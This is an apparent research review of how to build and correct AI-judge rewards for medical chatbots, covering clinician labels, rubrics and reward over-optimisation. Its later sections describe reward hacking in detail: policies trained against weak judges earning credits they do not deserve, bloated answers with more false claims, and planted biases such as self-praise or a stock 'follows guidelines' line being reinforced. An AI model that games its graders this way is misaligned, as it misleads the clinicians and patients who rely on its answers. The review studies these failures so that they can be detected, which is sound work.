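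The labelled cases must also resemble the unlabelled ones. Xia and colleagues use weights that allow for answers from another model, but they and Frankel and colleagues both assume that the labelled and unlabelled questions come from the same source. Labels on routine questions in English therefore cannot correct the judge's errors on emergencies or in Kinyarwanda. The labelled cases may also become less like the unlabelled ones as the policy's answers change during training.

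Cases can also be lost after selection. In the physicians' study, 21 of the 90 answers in one set dropped out because they were cut off or impossible to judge, and a disproportionate share of these were answers that both AI judges had called unsafe. A correction based on the remaining 69 would be least informative about the most disputed answers.

### A small average bias in a dangerous place

Even with perfect labels and a random sample, the judge's average bias may be the wrong thing to correct. Suppose 2% of 10,000 pairs concern emergencies, and on those pairs the judge prefers the reassuring answer 50 percentage points more often than clinicians do. If it has no bias on the other pairs, its average bias is 1 percentage point, which most teams would accept.

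An unbiased method such as PP-SSL or Debiased DPO would still, on average, fully correct the bias on emergencies, because the policy can learn to treat them differently. But 300 random labels would include only about six emergencies. If the judge and clinicians disagree on 60% of emergency pairs, a bias estimate of 50 points from six pairs would have a margin of error of 47 points.

ABC-Align would correct little of the bias here. With $B = 0.01$ and $S = 0.16$, $a^*$ would be only 0.16 even if every training step used all 300 labels. The same $a$ applies to every case, so 84% of the bias would remain in the emergencies too, or 42 of the 50 points. With 16 human-labelled cases per step, $a^*$ falls to 0.01 and the correction has almost no effect. The method is working as designed, because the judge is accurate on average and a small correction avoids adding noise.

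The remedy is to deliberately sample dangerous cases. Measuring the emergency bias to within 10 points would take about 135 labelled emergency pairs, nearly half of a 300-label budget. In the physicians' study, unsafe answers were too rare in ordinary samples to measure how many the judge caught, so the researchers collected another 72 answers from situations likely to produce unsafe ones, such as questions with information removed. They chose these by question and prompt because choosing by the judge's verdict would have distorted the result.

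A team that has found such cases should keep the correction for them separate. If it weights them back to their true frequency and adds them to a single average, emergencies again count for only 2% of that average. Giving them more weight means deciding that some errors matter more than others. Liu and colleagues make the general point that safety-critical uses may need stronger guarantees than an improvement on average. For ABC-Align, one simple precaution would be to hold $a$ at 1 for emergencies, accepting more noise there, and let it vary elsewhere.

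### No test with clinicians' labels

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on a loss corrected with clinicians' labels. The closest work improves the AI judge instead of correcting the loss. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) introduces PrecepTron, a 32-billion-parameter judge of clinical reasoning that a hospital can run on its own computers, and a benchmark of 9,217 physician scores across six clinical tasks. Its developers improved the judge's performance using only 93 physician-scored responses from two cases. This is encouraging for projects with small budgets, but nobody has reported training a policy on the improved judge's scores.

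Matching the label counts in the existing experiments would also be expensive. Xia and colleagues' default for summaries was about 3,000 target labels, which would cost roughly $27,000 at the Rwanda price if comparing two answers costs the same as rating one. A useful first trial could be smaller, training one policy on a few hundred labels from clinicians alone, another on a pool that gives those labels extra weight, and a third on a corrected loss. Other clinicians would then compare the policies' answers, with emergencies counted separately. Including the first two policies would be cheap, and without them a good result for the third would be hard to interpret.

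## Turning clinicians' judgement into scoring criteria

Written criteria stay useful longer than a corrected loss, which needs new human labels whenever the judge, the policy or the topic changes. Clinicians decide what a good answer should contain, and an AI judge checks thousands of answers against their list. Most attempts to build clinicians' judgement into a health reward work this way, and several research groups have trained policies with these rewards.

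### The rubric reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as the share of the available points that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the AI judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A "pitfall" criterion describes a likely mistake. It has a weight of 0.9, which an answer earns by avoiding the mistake.

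Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever" and the policy replies: "Offer plenty of fluids and check the temperature under the arm every four hours. Most fevers pass within three days." With an invented rubric, the reply scores as follows:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age or gives advice for each age group | 1.0 | No | 0 |
| Explains when to seek urgent care | 1.0 | No | 0 |
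| Recommends fluids | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |
| Total | 3.9 | | 1.9 |

A reply that would not send a seriously ill newborn to hospital gets a reward of 1.9 / 3.9, or 0.49. Almost half of its points (0.9) come from not mentioning aspirin, and a blank reply would get 0.23 for the same reason. In GRPO this does no harm as long as every answer in the group avoids aspirin, because the 0.9 then cancels out. It would matter if the team used a score threshold to decide which answers were acceptable.

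Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list of criteria and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. Policies trained this way did best overall. But this method gives no separate verdict on each criterion, so it is harder to find out why an answer scored badly.

### Clinicians' criteria, reference answers and AI alone

A language model can write the criteria instead of clinicians. For their main medical dataset, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write an average of 7.5 criteria for each of about 20,000 questions, using reference answers from existing datasets as a stand-in for expert guidance. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model trained on the judge's overall scores without a rubric.

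A second experiment compared sources of criteria directly. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by AI alone | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |
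| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |

A reference answer added 7.8 points when the judge gave one overall score and 3.9 points when AI wrote criteria. The AI-written criteria that did best therefore drew on reference answers, which were probably the physician-approved ones that come with HealthBench. If so, the criteria still depended on human judgement, because a physician decided what to tell the patient and the AI turned that into a checklist. Providing reference answers may be a better use of a clinician's time than writing criteria, since answering patients is a familiar task.

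The 1.1-point lead over physicians' criteria is too small to show that AI writes better criteria. In another of the paper's experiments, a policy trained with what appears to be the same recipe scored 37.2%, so results can differ by more than 1.1 points between runs. Still, the physician-written criteria did no better, even though the test used criteria from the same source, which should have given them an advantage.

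The gap between 35.9% and 32.0% also depends on which AI writes the criteria. Without reference answers, GPT-4o's criteria led to a score of 34.2%, close to the score from physicians' criteria, while criteria from five other models led to scores of 31.1–32.7%. Newer models may have less need for reference answers.

Removing the importance labels from the criteria changed the score only slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that AI is poor at writing pitfalls because it has to anticipate how a model will fail, which often takes clinical experience.

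No clinician rated the trained models' answers in any of these experiments. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the main results. Although the test criteria came from physicians, a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading mistakes would have benefited from them in the test too.

### Physicians revising AI drafts

For *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions, each with two chatbot answers, from public preference datasets. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric of 7–20 criteria to fit the majority's choice. One physician then reviewed the draft, and another checked the changes. If they disagreed, the draft went back for another round. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

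The physicians matched the original users' choices only 60–64% of the time, so relabelling the pairs was worthwhile. The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on the project, which cost $15,173, or $2.16 per question. That is less than a quarter of the cost of having one clinician rate one answer in Rwanda. If the hours cover the whole process, each choice, review or check took about a minute on average, which leaves little time for careful reading.

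The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on the drafts and on the revised versions to see what the revisions added. The table's last column shows results on the safety and ethics section of LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark. The table also includes criteria built from reusable principles, described below.

| Criteria used in training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all | Safety and ethics |
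|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| AI drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Physician-revised drafts | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

Physicians' revision of the draft criteria raised the overall HealthBench score by 4.1 points but the score on hard questions by only 1.7. The safety score was 3.6 points lower with the revised criteria than with the drafts, which doesn't support Lyu and colleagues' claim that the physicians' edits made safety-critical behaviour more consistent.

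The comparison also understates the physicians' contribution, because GPT-5.1 was told which answer they preferred when it wrote the drafts, but not why. DeLucia and colleagues found that AI judges often reach the same verdicts as clinicians for different reasons. A physician with a minute to review a plausible list might approve reasons that had nothing to do with the original choice.

AI judges produced both the training rewards and the HealthBench grades. The training judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 verdicts, but this doesn't show that either model agrees with clinicians.

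### Reusable criteria

Criteria written for one question can't be reused for another, and GRPO needs many questions. Lyu and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on more distinct questions worked better than repeating a smaller set. They therefore grouped the physicians' criteria by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, then worked with physicians to condense them into 119 general principles. For a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the situation, retrieves about 23 principles and turns them into specific criteria.

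On the original questions, criteria based on these principles did as well on HealthBench as criteria that physicians had revised one by one. The physicians' work therefore seems to carry over to other questions. With the additional questions, the score of a larger model with 30 billion parameters rose from 15.0 to 33.4 on the hard set.

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed the criteria further, starting from the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's "health data" tasks, such as writing clinical notes and interpreting test results. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, then the researchers cleaned up the groups and wrote 29 general criteria. Two experts from the research lab checked 500 of the matches between specific and general criteria. This took several weeks, compared with 11 months for the work of HealthBench's physicians, but Health-SCORE depends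 on the physicians' work.

An AI model selects which of the 29 criteria suit each conversation, 11.5 on average. An answer gains a point for each desirable criterion it meets and loses a point for each undesirable one, with no other weighting. Selection was essential. Qwen3-8B scored 34.5 out of 100 with it, but 5.1 when all 29 criteria were applied to every conversation.

GPT-4.1 used physicians' criteria to grade the models' responses to conversations held out of training. Qwen3-8B scored 27.8 when trained with a single instruction to follow the user's request, 32.1 with criteria GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt, and 34.5 with Health-SCORE. Yang and colleagues report that training on the physicians' original criteria gave similar results to Health-SCORE. They trained each version once, and the held-out conversations came from a set of only 477, so the 2.4-point lead over AI-written criteria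 is uncertain. Both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B also scored higher with Health-SCORE on a Chinese benchmark with different criteria, which is better evidence that it works beyond HealthBench.

Some of the gain may come from the prompt, which included the selected criteria during training. Adding these criteria to GPT-5's prompt, without any training, raised its context-awareness score from 23 to 50. A fair test of the reward would compare policies given the same criteria in their prompts.

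In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a note about a child's ear infection, and the original Qwen3-32B added examination findings, such as a bulging eardrum, that nobody had reported. After training with the reward, the model used only the facts in the request. Answers also became shorter, averaging 364 tokens (word fragments), compared with 683 before training and 425 after training on physicians' criteria. One of the 29 criteria penalises verbosity, so a rubric does not have to favour long answers.

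Condensing criteria loses detail, though. A physician's criterion for one patient might specify the correct drug and dose. The general version requires only that the answer follow the latest guidelines, so accurate scoring depends on the judge's knowledge of those guidelines. Another of the 29 criteria is that the answer "should provide a combination therapy", which is right for some illnesses and wrong for others, so its usefulness depends on whether the AI model selects it for the right cases.

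### RubricsTree and small models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google built RubricsTree, a larger reusable set of more than 100 yes/no criteria for scoring a personal health assistant that can read data from wearable devices. The criteria are arranged in a tree, from broad areas such as medical skills down to single checks. An AI model works down from the top and follows only the branches relevant to the question. Its selection of criteria agreed with experts' about 81% of the time.

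The tree also sets the weights. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches below it, so a criterion's weight is

$$W = \prod_{i} \frac{1}{n_i}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of branches at each split on the way down. If the tree first splits in two, and one half contains 4 criteria and the other 20, each criterion in the first half has a weight of 12.5% and each in the second 2.5%. This saves arguments about weights, but it means that the layout of the tree decides how much a warning about chest pain counts. Adding more checks beside it would reduce its weight without anyone intending that.

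The human judgement came from a nine-person panel that reviewed about 4,000 user questions. Eight were health researchers or engineers, and only one was a physician. A second panel of five health experts and one physician then tested the criteria. Its agreement with the AI judge (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for Winslow and colleagues' earlier Google system. But the panels were only "mostly disjoint", and the physician appears to be the same person on both. The result shows that an AI judge can apply this group's criteria, but not that physicians in general would choose them.

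The tree was less reliable at detecting omissions. When the assistant received false health data, its answers scored lower than normal ones at least 97% of the time. When the team instead removed important care instructions from the assistant's prompt, its answers scored lower 63–76% of the time.

Using RubricsTree as the GRPO reward raised the HealthBench scores of Qwen models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by 66.7%, 55.3% and 40.3%, respectively. The test covered users' questions and scored answers only on criteria that physicians had strongly agreed on. These are relative gains, so a rise from 12 to 20 points would count as 66.7%, and the smallest model's larger gain may partly reflect a lower starting score. Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a model trained with a different reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tree. As in the other studies,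 the test used physicians' criteria, but no physicians rated the trained models' answers.

Gunjal and colleagues offer better evidence that rubrics help small models when those models act as judges. They trained policies with judges of different sizes, and the policies scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics and between 22.0% and 25.4% without. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, where they raised the score by 4.7 points. A hospital that wants to run its own judge might therefore gain more from good criteria than from a larger model.

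### Using disagreements to revise the criteria

The first version of a rubric usually has faults. Gupta and Joshi note that rubric rewards can fail because of misspecified criteria as well as wrong verdicts. To find the faults, a team can ask clinicians which answer in each pair is better, then score the same pairs with the rubric and examine those where the clinicians' preferred answer scores lower.

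When a score looks wrong, experts first need to work out whether the judge or the criteria caused the error. *APTER* (2026) has experts confirm or override the judge's score only if the criteria are sound. Otherwise, they rewrite, remove or reweight the criterion that caused the problem, or add a missing one. Repairing a criterion also corrects the scores of later answers with the same fault.

Take the fever rubric again. Suppose a long answer meets all five criteria but leaves the advice on urgent care until the last paragraph. A short answer opens with that advice but does not explain how to take a temperature. Clinicians prefer the short one, so the team adds a criterion that the urgent-care advice must come first:

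| Weight of the new criterion | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| No new criterion | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The new criterion has to be worth more than 0.3, the weight of the criterion that the short answer misses. Labelling it "optional" would only produce a tie.

New criteria can also make a rubric worse. *Rubricon* (2026) describes an automated process that adds criteria and then prunes them. In one example, the original rubric ranked two answers in the same order as a physician-written rubric, with a margin of 0.042 between their scores. The added criteria reversed the order, giving a margin of −0.024, partly because they rewarded hedging over clarity. Removing the harmful criteria restored agreement with the physician-written rubric. The process also removed three other criteria because every answer met them.

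Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured how much bad criteria can reduce an AI judge's accuracy, using 300 difficult pairs of answers to general questions. Their Qwen3-8B judge picked the better answer 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics into good and poor partly by how well they separated the better answer from the worse, so a team choosing its rubric in advance would probably see a smaller difference.

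They also used preference pairs to find helpful rubrics automatically. An AI model proposed 16 rubrics for each pair, and the method measured how each one changed the judge's confidence in the preferred answer. A rubric counted as helpful only if the judge then chose correctly and with more confidence. Training on the most and least helpful rubrics raised the judge's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%. A health team could test proposed criteria on clinicians' choices in the same way. But a criterion such as "uses fewer than 200 words" would also look helpful if clinicians happened to prefer the shorter answers in those pairs. Clinicians should therefore read each criterion before the team adopts it.

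Asking clinicians to edit AI-drafted criteria may not reveal what is missing. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians reviewing criteria for spine patients marked 16.9% as irrelevant, modified 3.4% and added only 2.7%. Those reviewing obesity cases marked 6.0% as irrelevant and changed or added nothing. The drafts may have been nearly complete, but it is also easier to reject a criterion than to notice that one is missing. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026) keeps a proposed criterion if at least two of three experts vote for it, but the vote cannot add one that nobody proposed. Clinicians have a reason to look for missing criteria when they start from answers they disliked.

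Experts' comments on real work can also help. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learned criteria from such comments on documents, and the revised rubrics covered more of an expert-written rubric. In some fields they also added more unnecessary criteria, although overall agreement improved in four of six. A team can check for missing and unnecessary criteria with a method from *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026), which splits the AI's and clinicians' rubrics into single requirements and counts the matches. If an AI rubric has 14 requirements and includes 7 of the clinicians' 10, it covers 70% of theirs, but half of its own are extra. Some of the extras may still be useful, so a clinician has to review them.

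The revised rubric then needs testing on pairs that weren't used to revise it. Suppose a proposed criterion is useless and changes the preferred answer in ten pairs at random. About 5% of the time, at least eight of those changes will match the clinicians' judgement by chance, so a team that tries 20 useless criteria should expect about one to do this well. The test also needs a reasonable number of pairs. If the new rubric corrects 14 of 100 unseen pairs and gets 4 wrong that the old one got right, its 10-point gain has a margin of error of about 8 points.

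### What a list of criteria cannot express

Clinicians can read a rubric and object to it, which is its main advantage over a learned score. A reward model trained on the same clinicians' preferences would give a number without a reason. With a rubric, if a policy starts recommending unnecessary scans, the team can look for the criterion that rewards this and change it.

A weighted sum also treats each criterion as if its value did not depend on the others. Suppose a rubric gives one point for stating a dose of liquid medicine in millilitres and another for stating the strength of the liquid. An answer that states only the dose gets half the points, although it could be dangerous if the parent has a stronger version at home. The team can combine the two into one criterion, and some Health-SCORE criteria require an answer to pass two steps, but someone has to think of each combination in advance.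 A total can also let minor points make up for a serious error, unless the rubric has a criterion that acts as a veto.

Yes/no criteria miss differences in quality. If all eight answers in a GRPO group meet every criterion, they get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, even if one explains the danger clearly and another explains it in a way that few parents would understand. An overall score can reflect that difference, which may be why Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by having the judge give a single score based on the whole list. But the team then has to rely on the judge's general impression again, including any bias toward length or confident wording. With either scoring method, a policy can learn to satisfy an incomplete list without giving better advice.

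A finished rubric can also hide disagreement among the people whose judgements it is based on. In ClinAlign, the three physicians were unanimous on only 55.2% of pairs. For the rest, GPT-5.1 wrote criteria to justify the majority's choice, and the criteria do not show that one physician preferred the other answer. Recording the vote beside each rubric would take almost no effort and would let a team review the divided cases before training on them.

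## How optimisation makes a calibrated reward unreliable

Rubrics, score adjustments and corrected losses are all based on human judgements of answers produced before training. Training then moves the policy towards whatever answers earn the most reward, including ones the AI judge overrates, so a correction that was accurate at the start can be badly wrong a few hundred steps later.

### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

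Suppose a team has corrected its judge so that the average error on 300 human-rated answers is zero. Some individual scores are still too high and others too low. If these errors and the answers' real quality each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-scoring of eight answers will score about 0.20 above average. Only half of that difference reflects better quality, because picking the highest score also favours answers that the judge overrated.

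This effect wastes effort but does no lasting harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, real quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly.

Answers unlike any that people have rated are more dangerous. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 to any answer that ends "This advice follows current paediatric guidelines." None of the 300 rated answers ended that way, so the bonus could not be detected from the ratings. Density-ratio weights would not help, because they can only give more weight to answers that people have rated. If the policy writes the sentence once in a few hundred answers, GRPO reinforces it each time, and eventually most answers end with it.

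Whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the policy still solved 72.0% of the test problems, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. In another, the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", and the trained policy solved only 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

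A judge can also become less accurate because the answers improve. One judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Even if it never marked a right answer wrong, its $J$ would drop from 0.68 to 0.17. The survey compared different models, though, rather than one policy over the course of training.

### Early measurements of over-optimisation

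Over-optimisation means optimising for a reward so far that real quality stops improving or falls. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. As they optimised against the small models, the scores the large model gave first rose and then fell.

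They tested reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. By these formulas, best-of-$n$ loses its entire gain at four times the KL distance at which quality peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

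In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not raise the best true reward that a policy could reach at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings. DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a length correction did not fix this and may have made it worse.

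More labels helped, but reward models of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels improved results, but going through the same labels four times did not. Fitting a two-number correction to a good judge takes far fewer labels than training a reward model from scratch, so the 2,000 figure doesn't apply to it directly.

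Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far a given number of labels can take a policy. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the KL distance allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. If $p$ is 0.1, 300 comparisons support a KL distance of about 4.1, and 3,000 support about 6.4. Ten times the labels thus raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 25%. A team with few labels should stop early, since moving the policy further adds risk without any more information about what people want.

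In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. The best true reward grew roughly as the formula predicts, though for the smallest reward models a slightly different curve fitted about as well.

### A weak judge and a strong one

The closest evidence for health comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric. They did two runs with the same settings except for the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and GPT-OSS-120B in the other. They checked the results with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

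On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% and wrongly credited 4.8%.

To follow the errors during training, the team compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked at criteria the judge had newly marked as met. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel models reject:

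$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If an answer earns ten new credits of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65%. By the end, the panel disagreed with most of the points the policy was newly earning. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend. Repeating the weak-judge run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave nearly the same rise, so a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

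Even at the first checkpoint, the weak judge's exploitation rate was 39%, far above its 10.3% error rate in the check before training. The error rate counts all verdicts, most of which are easy, while the exploitation rate counts only verdicts that have just changed in the policy's favour. Some of those changes are probably random variation in the judge. A low error rate on a fixed sample is therefore weak evidence of the quality of what training adds.

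HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, showed the same split on 1,000 questions:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 400 | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising. The drop is only 1.5 points and comes from one run, but the panel's scores also peaked mid-training and then fell.

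### How people checked the panel

The reference panel consisted of AI models, so a mistake that all three share would distort the exploitation rate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts from 100 prompts, using macro-F1 (here out of 100):

| Judge | Macro-F1 against medical experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak judge) | 76.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 80.2 |
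| The three panel models | 79.7–80.9 |
| Panel, when all three must reject | 80.5 |

The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so some of the 15–21% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge run could be the panel's mistakes. The researchers call their rates a conservative lower bound because all three models had to reject a credit for it to count as rejected, but under this rule the panel agreed with the experts no better than its best members did alone.

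The weak and strong judges scored only about four points apart in this test, but the training runs that used them ended very differently. A team that chose its judge by agreement with clinicians might dismiss such a gap as minor.

The experts also rated answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, using different rubrics. Nobody compared the panel's scores with human ratings of the trained policy's answers, where a flaw that all the panel's judges miss would matter most.

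### Three ways the judge gave undeserved credit

GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases from the medical runs and two similar science runs. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented, using the question about a baby's fever:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the dose and the strength of the medicine. The answer gives only the dose. |
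| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for advice to seek urgent care. The answer only says that a high fever can be serious. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the temperature at which a newborn needs a doctor. The answer discusses temperature in general. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Better judges may therefore make the same kinds of errors, but fewer of them.

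The most common subtype, at 32.9%, was crediting an answer that met only one of two required conditions. Combining a medicine's dose and strength into one criterion therefore helps only if the judge checks both. Clinicians auditing a judge should look at such criteria first.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt:

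1. The policy sees the question and the rubric and writes ten answers.
2. The team computes the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers with the rubric in view.
3. It computes the same figure with the rubric removed, then subtracts the first figure from the second.

In symbols,

$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

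If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap nearer zero means that the policy's writing without the rubric is more like its writing with it. Writing with the rubric is a good target by the panel's standards, since even the untrained model scored 0.75 when given the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without it.

Within each run, the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91–0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving mid-training, when the panel's score also peaked. Across the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 points out of 100 on the panel's score, while following the training judge's reward lost 0.45–1.81 points.

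This makes the gap an easy way to detect judge error, but only if the rubric is right. A policy that has fully learned a bad rubric would have a gap of zero. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept shrinking to the end, even though other judges rated the answers as getting worse.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

In that run, the panel compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 500 medical questions. With the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show where the answers got worse:

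| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The probable cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. Rubric writers can list facts that belong in an answer much more easily than they can list all the ways it could mislead.

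As one would expect, the policy met more of the inclusion criteria after training (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others (49.6%, down from 51.6%). The share of disclaimer criteria it met rose from 26% to 60%. Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims grew along with the total number of claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy on a more balanced rubric, so this evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge.

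On HealthBench questions, the same policy's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and the judges without a rubric preferred the original model on 57% of the questions with a clear winner. The researchers link the smaller decline to HealthBench's better-balanced criteria, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and avoidance. But the policy was not trained on those criteria, so their balance cannot explain how it learned to write. The smaller decline may come from the questions instead.

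The comparison without rubrics was not neutral either, because its instructions, though sensible, favoured the original model's shorter answers. The judges had to count false claims, mark down a long list containing several errors, and rate conciseness as one of five qualities before giving an overall score. On HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the trained policy was clearly better, scoring 31.6% against the original model's 21.4%. Blinded testing with clinicians would be needed to settle which result patients should trust.

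### What happened when researchers planted a bias

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one known bias at a time. Their system, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever a second judge detects a particular feature:

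$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{feature present}$$

The features were certain words, a friendly closing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with each one, on HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had pulled the reward well above the rubric score and the feature was common among the top-scoring answers:

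| Feature that earned the bonus | HealthBench | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | Step 68 | Never |
| Certain words | Step 91 | Step 116 |
| Fixed format | Never | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Step 460 | Step 478 |

"Never" here means never during the training run. Wang and colleagues think the policy almost never produced these two features by chance, which would have left GRPO with nothing to reinforce. Longer training might have changed that.

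Among the six biases that the policy exploited, those initially associated with good answers took hold sooner. On HealthBench, a friendly closing was about as likely in good answers as in poor ones (an odds ratio of 1.02), while self-praise was less likely in good answers (0.57). The pattern rests on only six runs, but it is plausible because training on the rubric at first discourages a feature that appears mostly in poor answers.

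Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 when the reward included a bonus for certain words, and to 43.2 when the bonus was for friendly closings. When the bonus was for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

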